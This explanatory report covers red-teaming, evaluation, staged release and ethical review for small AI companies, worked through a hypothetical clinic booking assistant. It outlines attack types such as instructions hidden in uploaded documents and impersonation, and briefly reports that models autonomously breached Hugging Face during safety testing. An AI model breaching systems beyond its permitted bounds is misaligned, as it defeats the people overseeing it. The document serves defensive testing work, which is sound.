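# Red-teaming, staged release and the trade-off between speed and safety in young AI companies

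## What are red-teaming, staged release and ethical review?

Red-teaming, staged release and ethical review are ways for a company to find out what harm its AI product could do before many people depend on it. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the product fail or cause harm, so that the company finds weaknesses before others do. In a staged release, the company opens the product to successively larger or less trusted groups and decides whether to proceed before each expansion. An ethical review is a structured examination of who the product could harm, and it ends with a decision to build, change or drop the product. A related method is evaluation, which uses repeatable tests to measure how often a system behaves well or badly on a fixed set of cases.

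Large AI developers employ specialists for this work. In this report, a young AI company is one in its first years that sells a product built on AI and has a small staff and limited funds. Such a company may have nobody assigned to this work, and it has strong reasons to launch early.

A hypothetical company of ten people sells medical clinics an assistant that answers patients' written questions and books their appointments. The company pays another firm for access to the language model inside the product instead of training its own. It expects 50,000 patients to have about 20 exchanges each with the assistant every month, or about one million in total. An exchange is one message and its reply.

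### Who can prevent which failure

The ten-person company is near the end of a long supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped relationships among about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and cloud providers through model developers to application companies. They call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. They started from 36 large model providers, so their map is densest around those providers and thinner around small application companies.

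For the clinic assistant, the last few links matter most. The model supplier trains the model and sells access to the company, which turns the model into a product. The clinic buys the product, and patients use it. Legal writers label these roles inconsistently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the firm that adapts the model the "deployer", while the EU's AI Act applies that term to the business that uses the finished system.

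Each organisation in the chain knows something the others do not. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the developer knows the model's limitations and known failure modes but not how people will use it. The firm that customises the model for the setting where harm occurs is often smaller and less technically capable. The professional user, here the clinic, understands its own work best but may never hear of a flaw that the developer or the customising firm has already found. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so nobody could have reported them earlier.

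The supplier can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and can reduce how often it states falsehoods, but the supplier cannot check that the assistant gives the right emergency number for a particular town. The clinic can decide who on its staff reads urgent messages, and how soon. A patient can do little to prevent mistakes beyond noticing that a date looks wrong.

Most of the rest falls to the company, because buying a model leaves many choices open. The company writes the instructions that tell the assistant what to do when a patient mentions chest pain. It decides whether the assistant can reach the whole patient database or only the record of the patient who has logged in. The second option prevents the model from leaking other patients' records, because the software never fetches them. The company also chooses the assistant's tools, which determine whether it can change the calendar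 itself or only propose a time for a receptionist to confirm. Finally, it decides who may use the product and whether to advertise it as a booking aid or as a nurse available at all hours.

The company itself can see little of what its suppliers do to the model. Every firm in the chain can add standing instructions, known as system prompts, that alter the model's behaviour, but according to *Position is Power* (2025), each firm sees only the ones it wrote. Faults are also hard to repair. Hopkins and Klyman argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate and correct a faulty part. If the clinic assistant starts giving worse advice, the company may struggle to tell whether its own instructions or a change by the supplier caused the problem.

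### What each practice can find out

Red-teaming means looking for ways a product can fail. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". At the clinic company, a tester might pose as a parent who plays down a child's symptoms, or as a stranger trying to find out about somebody else's appointment.

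*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems. AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity, as explained in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

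People still disagree about what the term "red-teaming" covers. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed it to attacks on the model, and that it should cover the whole system and the people around it, and begin before anyone builds anything. Their argument is especially strong for a company that buys its model, because the company cannot retrain the model and can correct mistakes only in what it has built around it.

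Evaluation measures how often a failure happens. A clinician might write 300 patient messages and mark the right response to each. The company would then run every new version of the assistant on those messages and count the errors. The method descends from tests that buyers used to compare computers, a fairly common practice by 1976 according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, made a version of the method the norm in AI through its Common Task Framework. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), research under the framework shifted from grand claims about general intelligence to concrete problems. The benchmarks that grew out of it give everyone the same data and scoring rule.

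Red-teaming and evaluation cannot replace each other. A red team that finds twelve failures in two days has not measured how often an ordinary patient would meet one. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that red teams often miss bugs, especially when their access or resources are limited. An evaluation covers only the failures that somebody thought to include.

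A pilot by NIST (2025) illustrates how much results can differ between testing methods. NIST tested chatbots with fixed prompts, then with red-teamers, then with people using them in realistic settings, and scored the risk out of 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in realistic use. For an application that discusses television series without spoilers, the score instead rose from 2.29 to 3.55 to 4.29. NIST used only eight fixed prompts for the planner and three for the television application, so the scores are stronger evidence that the methods disagree than of the size of the disagreement.

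Staged release lets a company see what happens at small scale, with real patients and real consequences. The clinic company might begin with one clinic whose staff read every conversation. Before starting, it writes down stop rules, the conditions under which it will halt or reverse the release. It also prepares a rollback, which means returning users to an earlier version or withdrawing the product. Bengio and colleagues explain that staging leaves more options open if misuse or unexpected harm appears. A developer has far fewer options after publishing a model's parameters for download, known as open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Software firms had long tried new programs on small groups of beta testers before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

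Ethical review covers whether the company should build the product at all, which the other methods take as settled. Its best-known precedent is the review of medical research. In 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left men with syphilis untreated for decades, Congress made review boards a condition of federally funded research on people. For AI products, Majumdar and colleagues suggest asking at the outset whether the problem needs AI, and having those involved state what the system must never do. The clinic company might conclude that its assistant should book appointments and explain how to prepare for a blood test, but pass every message about symptoms to a nurse.

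### How AI products cause harm

A company that looks only for wrong answers will miss many other kinds of harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study, examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, and distinguished six mechanisms of harm. The product examples below come from that study, and the last column applies each mechanism to the clinic assistant.

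| Mechanism | Product example | In a clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer intends the harm | "Nudify" apps make sexual images of real people without their consent | The assistant quietly steers patients towards the dearest treatment |
| Misuse: a user turns the product to harm against the developer's intention | In 2023 users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' software | A violent former partner poses as a patient to learn when she will be at the clinic |
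| Attack: someone exploits a security weakness | An investigation found a way to make ChatGPT leak training data, including phone numbers | Hidden instructions in an uploaded document make the assistant reveal other bookings |
| AI failure: the system errs, malfunctions or shows bias | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of a programme's beneficiaries | The assistant tells a patient with an emergency to wait |
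| Failure of human oversight: the person in charge does not catch the error | Software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those tests invalid | A receptionist approves the assistant's list of non-urgent messages unread |
| Integration harm: the system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it | Starbucks' scheduling software fitted shifts to predicted store traffic and left staff with erratic hours | The assistant fills the calendar so fast that patients who telephone find no appointments left |

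In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failure, far more than to any other mechanism. But the database relies on press reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a spectacular misuse than a calendar that shuts out people who telephone, so the count probably understates how common integration harm is. Better testing can reduce AI failures, but it does little about a receptionist who has stopped reading. For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment before deployment that includes the people the system will affect, which is close to what ethical review means here.

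### Serious failures, external harm and exposure

A serious failure is an output or action that could injure someone, expose private data or cause a large loss. The clinic assistant could miss an emergency, disclose another patient's record or book an appointment wrongly. A wrong booking is usually a nuisance, but it becomes serious if the assistant schedules the follow-up to a worrying scan three months late.

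Missed emergencies are a realistic worry. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. (Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency.) The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the case described family or friends playing down the symptoms.

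The 52% figure comes from one product tested on deliberately hard cases, and other models have done better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Many answers were accurate and safe, and GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models underrated the urgency of some cases. A company that buys a good model can therefore reasonably expect fewer missed emergencies, but still some.

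The patient who suffers from such a mistake is not the company's customer, since the clinic pays the bill. Harm to people other than the company and its paying customers is called external harm. Downstream harm is broader, covering any harm to users or others after release, including a clinic's lost income from an empty afternoon. The distinction matters because an injured patient, unlike a clinic that loses money, has no contract to cancel. Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product doesn't include its full cost to society, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce the harm.

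The harm from a given failure rate depends on exposure, the number of times a product is used over a period. Suppose, with invented figures, that one exchange in a thousand describes a real emergency and that the assistant misses one emergency in a hundred. It would then miss one emergency in every 100,000 exchanges. With a million exchanges a month, the clinic company should expect ten missed emergencies.

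A small test would probably not reveal the problem. If each exchange fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* exchanges is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 1/100,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary exchanges has about a 1% chance of revealing a failure. Over a month of full use, the chance of at least one failure exceeds 99.99%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that a model that gave only safe answers in a small beta test can still give dangerous ones in a large deployment. They add that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to draw a bad answer. In the clinic example, those queries are the emergencies, and 1,000 ordinary exchanges would contain about one. If a clinician instead wrote 200 test emergencies as hard as the real ones, the same assistant would have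 about an 87% chance of missing at least one.

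## Why do many young AI companies launch with little testing?

Companies that build products on bought models usually do some testing, but much of it is informal and happens after launch, on users. Young companies face particular pressure to work this way, partly because their investors may not know how to judge a careful test.

### How companies test in practice

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, reports interviews with 19 people who develop products on large language models, mostly models made by other firms. Six of them worked in organisations of 50 people or fewer. Twelve described starting with a "vibe check", which means trying the product by hand and judging its answers by feel, but only three could explain with any clarity what they did. Seventeen collected user feedback, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A researcher working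 on legal software found those buttons of little use because they didn't show which of several possible errors had occurred. An engineer whose product summarises clinical conversations said that one wrong word could negate the rest of a report, yet his team had no formal evaluation process.

Many of these teams also struggled to act on what they found. When an answer was bad, they could not tell whether the fault lay in their instructions, the documents the system had retrieved or the model. A test that leads to no repair is easy to cut when a deadline is close. Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a reasonable adaptation to models whose output varies between runs. That is fair for qualities such as tone, but an afternoon of trying the clinic assistant by hand would almost never turn up a failure that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges.

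Two other studies support this. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, 26% had no explicit criteria for a good result, and 63% had little confidence that updates to the model improved their product. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Three quarters of its case-study teams had no prepared set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on methods that require people to be using the product already, such as user feedback, monitoring the live product and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions.

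### Principles without priority

Surveys of AI startups have asked more about ethics policies than about testing. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) draws on 225 responses from 3,790 startups contacted worldwide between January and March 2021, a 6% response rate. On average, the companies were about four years old and had 36 employees. Of the 160 in the main analysis, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical principles for AI.

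Bessen and colleagues also asked what companies had given up to follow those principles. Thirty-seven companies had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the companies with principles had taken at least one of these steps. The researchers acknowledge that some companies may have credited their principles with decisions they would have made anyway.

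About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones. After adjusting for size, location and differences in who responded, Bessen and colleagues found that startups sharing data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles. The difference was 24 points for startups that had deleted data or reassigned staff to comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Pressure from a partner or regulator would explain both results, but the models accounted for only about 3% of the variation between companies.

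The working paper's findings on funding are mixed. Its abstract links institutional investment after the seed stage to having principles. In the main comparison, however, companies with such investors were 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The relationship was positive only in a model that combined two measures of funding. The abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), no longer mentions funding.

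In *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (2024), Impink reports on a larger round of the survey, with 376 responses. Merely having an ethics policy was unrelated to later funding, but startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minority groups tended to raise more. This doesn't establish that investors rewarded them for those actions, since a company with good prospects can more easily afford to refuse a customer.

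The original survey ended 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, and its questions suit companies that train their own models. The clinic company has no training data to drop, so its costly choice might be to turn away a clinic that wants the assistant to advise patients on their symptoms overnight. A company could also have sincere principles, and act on them, without measuring how often its product fails.

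*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, on responsible AI, which includes work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of the studies describe companies giving this work less priority than other AI development. Employees told researchers that they had to fit evaluations into schedules set by product teams, and that managers resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

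Six of the studies found that startups had even more trouble than large firms in getting support for this work. Founders often recognised the value of checking for bias, but they had no dedicated team for it and could spare little effort while struggling to keep their companies alive. Since 2023, studies of large firms have more often found specialised staff, routine fairness testing and red-teaming that includes outside users.

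Most of the studies in the review rely on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI have an obvious reason to say it needs more resources. Still, the complaint recurs across so many companies and years that it is hard to dismiss. The comparison between startups and large firms is less certain.

Deng and colleagues also report that teams won managers' support for making AI decisions easier to explain once customers asked for it, and that regulation had a similar effect. A clinic that demands test results before signing a contract could therefore do more for testing at the ten-person company than a written set of principles would.

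### Money, investors and rivals

A startup that spends more than it earns has a limited number of months before its money runs out, known as its runway. To raise more, it usually has to show investors progress, such as a working product or paying customers. Testing uses up runway without producing either. Testing also needs people, and startups now take longer to hire their first employee. The median time from incorporation to that hire rose from 214 days in 2019 to 284 in 2024, according to *Startups Are Waiting Longer to Make Their First Hire* (Walker, 2025).

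For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage AI startups in the United States. Many cared about scientific rigour and described careful checks on their data and models, but investors and customers often did not share that interest. Two founders who had presented the scientific merits of their technology recalled investors dismissing it as a "science project" or a "high school project". One entrepreneur warned that venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies in the hope of rapid growth, might impose timelines suited to ordinary software. Several founders hoped to build their ethical values into the product later but had made little progress.

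Some founders felt pressure to make their results look good. One said that outsiders expected at least 90% accuracy, so his company might count an answer as correct if it appeared among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three. Another tried training his models on more varied data so they would work better on new cases, but his results then looked worse than those of competitors who used less realistic data.

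The clinic company could face the same problem. With the invented failure rates used earlier, its assistant handles 99% of emergencies correctly. Because emergencies are rare, it also completes 99.999% of all exchanges without missing an emergency. If the company reports the first figure and a rival with an identical assistant reports the second, a hurried buyer may well choose the rival.

Some founders resisted the pressure by turning down investors whose goals conflicted with their own, and others used crowdfunding to keep control. But founders with few offers cannot be so selective, and Winecoff and Watkins note that women and Black and Latino founders raise less money than others. The study's sample was small and predates current products, so it is better evidence of what the pressures are than of how common they are.

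Reframe Venture, which works with investors on responsible practices, surveyed 56 venture capital professionals with two partner organisations between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years' experience. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*.

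The survey probably overstates investors' enthusiasm. After 50 people had taken part, Johannes and Hannah used a Reframe Venture newsletter to ask readers to join, hoping to reach 100. Investors who already cared about the subject were more likely to see that request and respond. Even so, the low scores respondents gave their own firms fit what founders told Winecoff and Watkins. Investors cannot reward a company for thorough testing if they cannot distinguish it from testing that merely makes the product look good.

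Founders also hear that speed is good in itself. Saerom Lee, now a management professor at the Wharton School, founded a technology startup as a student. He told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that his investors urged him to move fast, outpace competitors and avoid bureaucracy, and he blames that advice for the company's collapse. The book *Blitzscaling*, by Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh, made a popular case for very rapid growth. That case appeals to founders partly because they fear that a rival may quickly copy their product and take the market first. Theorists model this competition as a race between firms.

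### Launching early and growing early

There are good reasons to launch early. Founders often cannot tell whether anyone wants a product until people use it, so they can spend a year perfecting something nobody wants. Users also judge a product differently from its developers. A participant told van der Maden and colleagues about a test session in which the technical staff saw a bug while the person using the system was delighted with what it had done.

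Demands for proof can also keep useful products off the market. One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that her company had moved away from medical products she thought could save lives, partly because approval from the US Food and Drug Administration was expensive and difficult to get. The company turned to something more profitable that she considered less useful to society.

Research on A/B testing supports learning from real use. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,000 startups worldwide from 2015 to 2018, about 17% of which used A/B testing software at some point. Adoption was associated with 11% more page views, and adopters introduced new products at a rate 9% to 18% higher than other startups. Younger companies that used the software were also more likely to end up with no visitors. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji interpret this as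 failing faster, which can be a benefit if it stops founders from spending years on a hopeless idea.

The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), estimates a much larger improvement in performance, of 30% to 100% after a year of use. The size of the benefit should be treated with caution because the two estimates differ so much, and because well-run companies may be more likely to adopt such tools. Neither version measures harm. For example, a clinic assistant that reassured every patient might be widely used while missing emergencies.

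Rapid growth has a poorer record. In *When do startups scale*, Lee and Kim (2024) studied when startups begin to scale, or commit resources to expanding their customer base. Companies don't announce that moment, so Lee and Kim used the date of a startup's first job advertisement for a manager or salesperson. They drew on 6.3 million advertisements from more than 38,000 US startups founded after 2010, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary.

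Startups that began scaling within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. Lee and Kim found no sign that early scaling made a company more likely to be bought or to sell shares to the public, the usual ways for investors to make their money back. Early scalers also ran fewer A/B tests. The researchers think scaling early makes a business harder for rivals to copy but commits the company to an idea before it has learned whether the idea works. They think the risk of committing too early usually outweighs the protection from rivals.

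The pattern was especially strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users and are the standard example in arguments for rapid growth. Lee allows for exceptions, such as markets where a company can only win by becoming a monopoly. The study also can't establish cause and effect, because overconfident founders might both hire salespeople early and make other mistakes.

Launching early and scaling early are separate decisions. A company launches when it gives its first real users access, and it scales when it commits money and staff to reaching many more. A few users are enough for founders to learn most of what they need to know at first, such as whether patients will use an AI assistant at all.

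If the clinic company's 50,000 patients are spread evenly over 50 clinics, each clinic produces 20,000 exchanges a month. At the failure rate used earlier, the company should expect one missed emergency every five months if it launches at one clinic, compared with ten a month if it launches at all 50. A patient who has an emergency at that one clinic is no safer, but the company can learn whether people want the product while exposing far fewer of them to its mistakes.

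### What a four-week delay costs

How much a delay costs a company depends on when it happens. In this invented example, the clinic company has $1.82 million in the bank and spends $35,000 a week, so its money would last 52 weeks without income. It plans to launch at the end of week 16. After that it gains one clinic a week, each paying $200 a week. The founders expect raising more money to take 24 weeks, so they must start talking to investors by the end of week 28.

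During a four-week delay, the company spends $140,000, or 7.7% of its funds. This figure overstates the financial loss, because the company would have spent most of that money on salaries and bills anyway. But it does lose four weeks in the market, as the table shows. A clinic-week is one clinic using the product for one week.

| | Launch on schedule | Launch four weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics at week 28 | 12 | 8 |
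| Clinic-weeks of use by week 28 | 78 | 36 |
| Clinics at week 52 | 36 | 32 |
| Income by week 52 | $133,200 | $105,600 |

The delay costs the company $27,600 in income, less than a week's spending, but the damage to its case for investment is more serious. When the founders meet investors, they have a third fewer clinics as customers and less than half as much experience of the product in use. If they had planned to launch at the end of week 24, the same delay would have left them with no customers when fundraising began. A founder who resists four weeks of testing just before launch may therefore be protecting the company's survival.

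The company can reduce this loss by testing while it builds, when testing need not delay the launch. It can also launch on schedule and delay growth instead. If it opens to one clinic on schedule and makes the others wait four weeks, it reaches week 28 with nine clinics and 48 clinic-weeks of use. To do this responsibly, it would still have to test enough before the launch to protect the first clinic's patients. The company's calculation of what it loses by delaying does not include injuries to those patients.

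## How can a small team red-team its product before launch?

A small team can run a useful first round of red-teaming in about a month, alongside its other work. The best evidence on the time required comes from a 2025 pilot in Singapore, run by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The pilot involved 17 organisations that used generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) found that many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, spread over two to four weeks. Most used a few hundred test cases.

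The clinic company spends $35,000 a week on ten people, or about $87.50 per person-hour. A hundred hours of their time would cost $8,750, plus a clinician's fees. The company should probably budget for more, because the firms in the pilot were specialists and most already had their own testing software.

### Listing what can go wrong

The team starts by writing down everything the assistant can read, write and trigger. The assistant reads patients' messages, the documents they upload, the clinic's advice sheets and the logged-in patient's record. It writes replies to patients and notes to staff. It can trigger a booking, a cancellation or an alert to a nurse. The engineers should check this list against the software's actual permissions, which may be wider than intended.

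The team then asks who each of these abilities could hurt, and how. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024, also starts with possible harms and works backwards to how they could happen. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that starting with attack techniques is less likely to produce findings that matter in practice.

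The ranked list for the clinic assistant might look like this, with the most severe failures first and, where severity is similar, those that nobody is likely to catch in time.

| Failure | Who it could hurt | Would anyone catch it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Treats an emergency as routine | The patient | Probably not, if the patient trusts the reply |
| Reveals another person's record | The person whose record it is | No, the disclosure is immediate |
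| Postpones an urgent follow-up | The patient | Only if a receptionist checks the change |
| Gives wrong instructions for preparing for a test | The patient | Often, when the patient arrives |
| Misunderstands someone who writes poor English | The patient | Sometimes, if the patient telephones instead |
| Books the wrong time for a routine visit | The patient and the clinic | Usually |

The failures ranked lowest may well be the most common. The ranking determines where the clinician's limited hours go, and it depends heavily on the product. In the Singapore pilot, the health technology agency Synapxe worried that its public health chatbot might give advice that endangered someone's wellbeing, for example about alcohol. Changi General Hospital, whose tool summarises medical reports, worried about wrong facts and wrong follow-up recommendations.

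### Writing the test cases

A test case describes the patient's situation, the messages the patient sends, and what the assistant must and must not do. The team should decide on the right response before running the test, because it is easy to excuse a wrong answer afterwards if it is well written. In one case, a patient asks to move an appointment and mentions halfway through that her chest has felt tight since the morning. To pass, the assistant must give her the emergency number and alert the nurse, not just offer her a new appointment time.

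IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide, suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It also advises varying the prompts by type of user and writing style.

Most test cases should involve ordinary patients. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most safety research assumes a hostile user, but they think harmful output is probably worse when someone triggers it by accident. Their team has tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or who say they intend to harm themselves.

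A good way to extend the set is to take one emergency and change a single detail at a time. The patient could misspell the symptoms, write in another language or insist that the pain is only heartburn. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, gives reasons to try each of these. Several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. In another benchmark, models handled a false statement well when told that someone else believed it, but did much worse when the user believed it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. That model is now old, but the patient who insists on heartburn presents the same difficulty.

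The set also needs non-urgent messages, because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would pass every emergency test but be useless to the clinic. The pilot's testers checked for a similar problem in Changi Airport's chatbot by counting how many of the requests it refused it should have answered.

Some cases should cover deliberate attacks, which for this product are mainly impersonating another patient, hiding instructions in an uploaded document and wearing down the assistant's restrictions over a long conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so a small team can do much of this itself. Ordinary software flaws matter too. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found an outdated component in a video-processing product that could give an attacker access to internal systems. If nobody at the clinic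 company knows software security, a specialist should spend a day or two on the product.

The company needs a clinician from the beginning to say which messages are urgent and what a safe reply would contain. Receptionists know better than clinicians how patients write. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes a suitable division of labour, in which members of the public write prompts and experts check or modify them. NIST also advises that testers not be directly involved in developing the system. That is hard in a company of ten, but it could ask one of its salespeople and a receptionist from a client clinic to do some of the testing.

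### Running the tests in isolation

Before testing begins, the company should make a separate copy of the product with invented patients and a dummy calendar. The copy should have no access to live records, outgoing messages or the open internet, so that a tester can't cancel a real patient's scan.

Isolation matters more as AI systems become more able to act without supervision. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that OpenAI's models had autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. The clinic assistant has far fewer tools and is much less dangerous, but it is also much easier to separate from live systems.

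OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to isolate agents that write software. Another language model generates the responses that real tools would have given. This works only if the simulation is realistic. OpenAI made it more realistic by giving the simulator the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to some data. After that, a model trying to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did about as well as chance. The clinic company can manage with a dummy calendar, provided that it behaves like the real one when, say, two patients request the same slot.

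Three or four people might first spend two days trying by hand to cause the failures on the ranked list, following up anything odd and saving every conversation. The team can then automate these tests and run each one several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently. If a test fails in one run out of ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have about a 65% chance.

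Free software can help with repetitive testing. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies prompts, varies them, runs automated attacks and scores the answers. Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, runs tests from IMDA's guide. A user following the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* connects the application, picks a test such as data disclosure, chooses the number of prompts and receives a grade from A to E.

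An A grade for data disclosure would be weak evidence that the clinic company's product protects patients' records. IMDA itself warns that general benchmarks do not cover the specific sensitive data an application can access, so the company must write its own test cases for that data.

IMDA was still adding tests to Moonshot in January 2026 and planned to add more that year. Before relying on either tool, a company should check when its developers last updated it and whether they respond to reported faults, since an abandoned tool will not include newer attacks. Some instructions also go out of date quickly. Moonshot's example uses GPT-4o to grade the answers, and a company should substitute a current model.

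### Grading the answers

The company can use a short script to check whether the assistant alerted the nurse, changed the right appointment or opened a record it should not have touched. The quality of medical advice is harder to judge. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used language models as graders, usually with people checking a sample of their judgements. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that these graders work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine and other specialised fields.

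Changi General Hospital's tests show how to reduce this dependence on a model's judgement. The hospital's tool extracts facts from medical reports and recommends when each patient should return. The original plan was to compare only the final output with a clinician's answer. The testing firm SoftServe also compared the extracted facts with a correct set, then used a script to work out what the medical guideline recommended for those facts. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can now tell whether the tool misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Many of the developers whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed found bad answers without knowing what caused them, and this method partly solves that problem.

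An average score can also hide a dangerous error. In the pilot report's example, a colonoscopy summary might be good in every other respect but give the wrong number of polyps, which could make it worthless. The clinic company should therefore fail any reply that misses an emergency, however polite and accurate the rest is.

The team must then check the grader. If failures are rare, a grader that approves everything will agree with the clinician almost all the time, so overall agreement is a poor measure. A better test is to collect, say, 50 replies that the clinician has judged dangerous and count how many the grader rejects. If it rejects 40, it misses one in five. The clinician should also read a random sample of the replies the grader approved. Reading 300 at two minutes each takes ten hours, which is practical before a launch but not after every small change.

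### Fixing failures and keeping the tests

Changing the model's instructions is the easiest fix, but a restriction in the software is usually stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model may reveal any private information in its input if that input also includes untrusted text. Limiting which records the assistant can reach therefore protects them much better than telling it to keep them confidential. For emergencies, the company could send every message that mentions certain symptoms straight to a nurse, whatever reply the model has drafted.

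Every fix can cause new failures. If the company tells the assistant to be more cautious about chest pain, the assistant may start telling people with sore muscles to go to hospital. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training techniques meant to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. Changes to instructions, as opposed to training, can plausibly have similar effects. The team should therefore rerun the whole test set after each fix. Microsoft alternated several rounds of red-teaming and repair on its Phi-3 models.

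The company then turns each failure it finds, along with a few variations, into a permanent test. It runs these tests automatically whenever it changes the assistant's instructions, documents or tools, and whenever the supplier changes the model. Software developers call this regression testing. Suppose the assistant once missed a stroke because the patient described it as a "funny turn". Without a permanent test, an engineer who shortens the instructions six months later could bring the failure back without noticing.

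Red-team tests cannot measure how often the product fails, because they overrepresent strange cases and the team has spent weeks making the product pass them. To measure that rate, the company needs a separate set of cases that represents real use and that nobody has used to improve the product. The team gives both sets of results to whoever can stop the launch.

### How many clean tests are enough?

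Suppose the clinic company runs *n* representative tests and sees no failures. The real failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the results is the one that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

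| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Even after 3,000 tests without a failure, the clinic company's product could still fail 1,000 times a month at its expected level of use. The true number could be far lower, but the tests cannot establish that.

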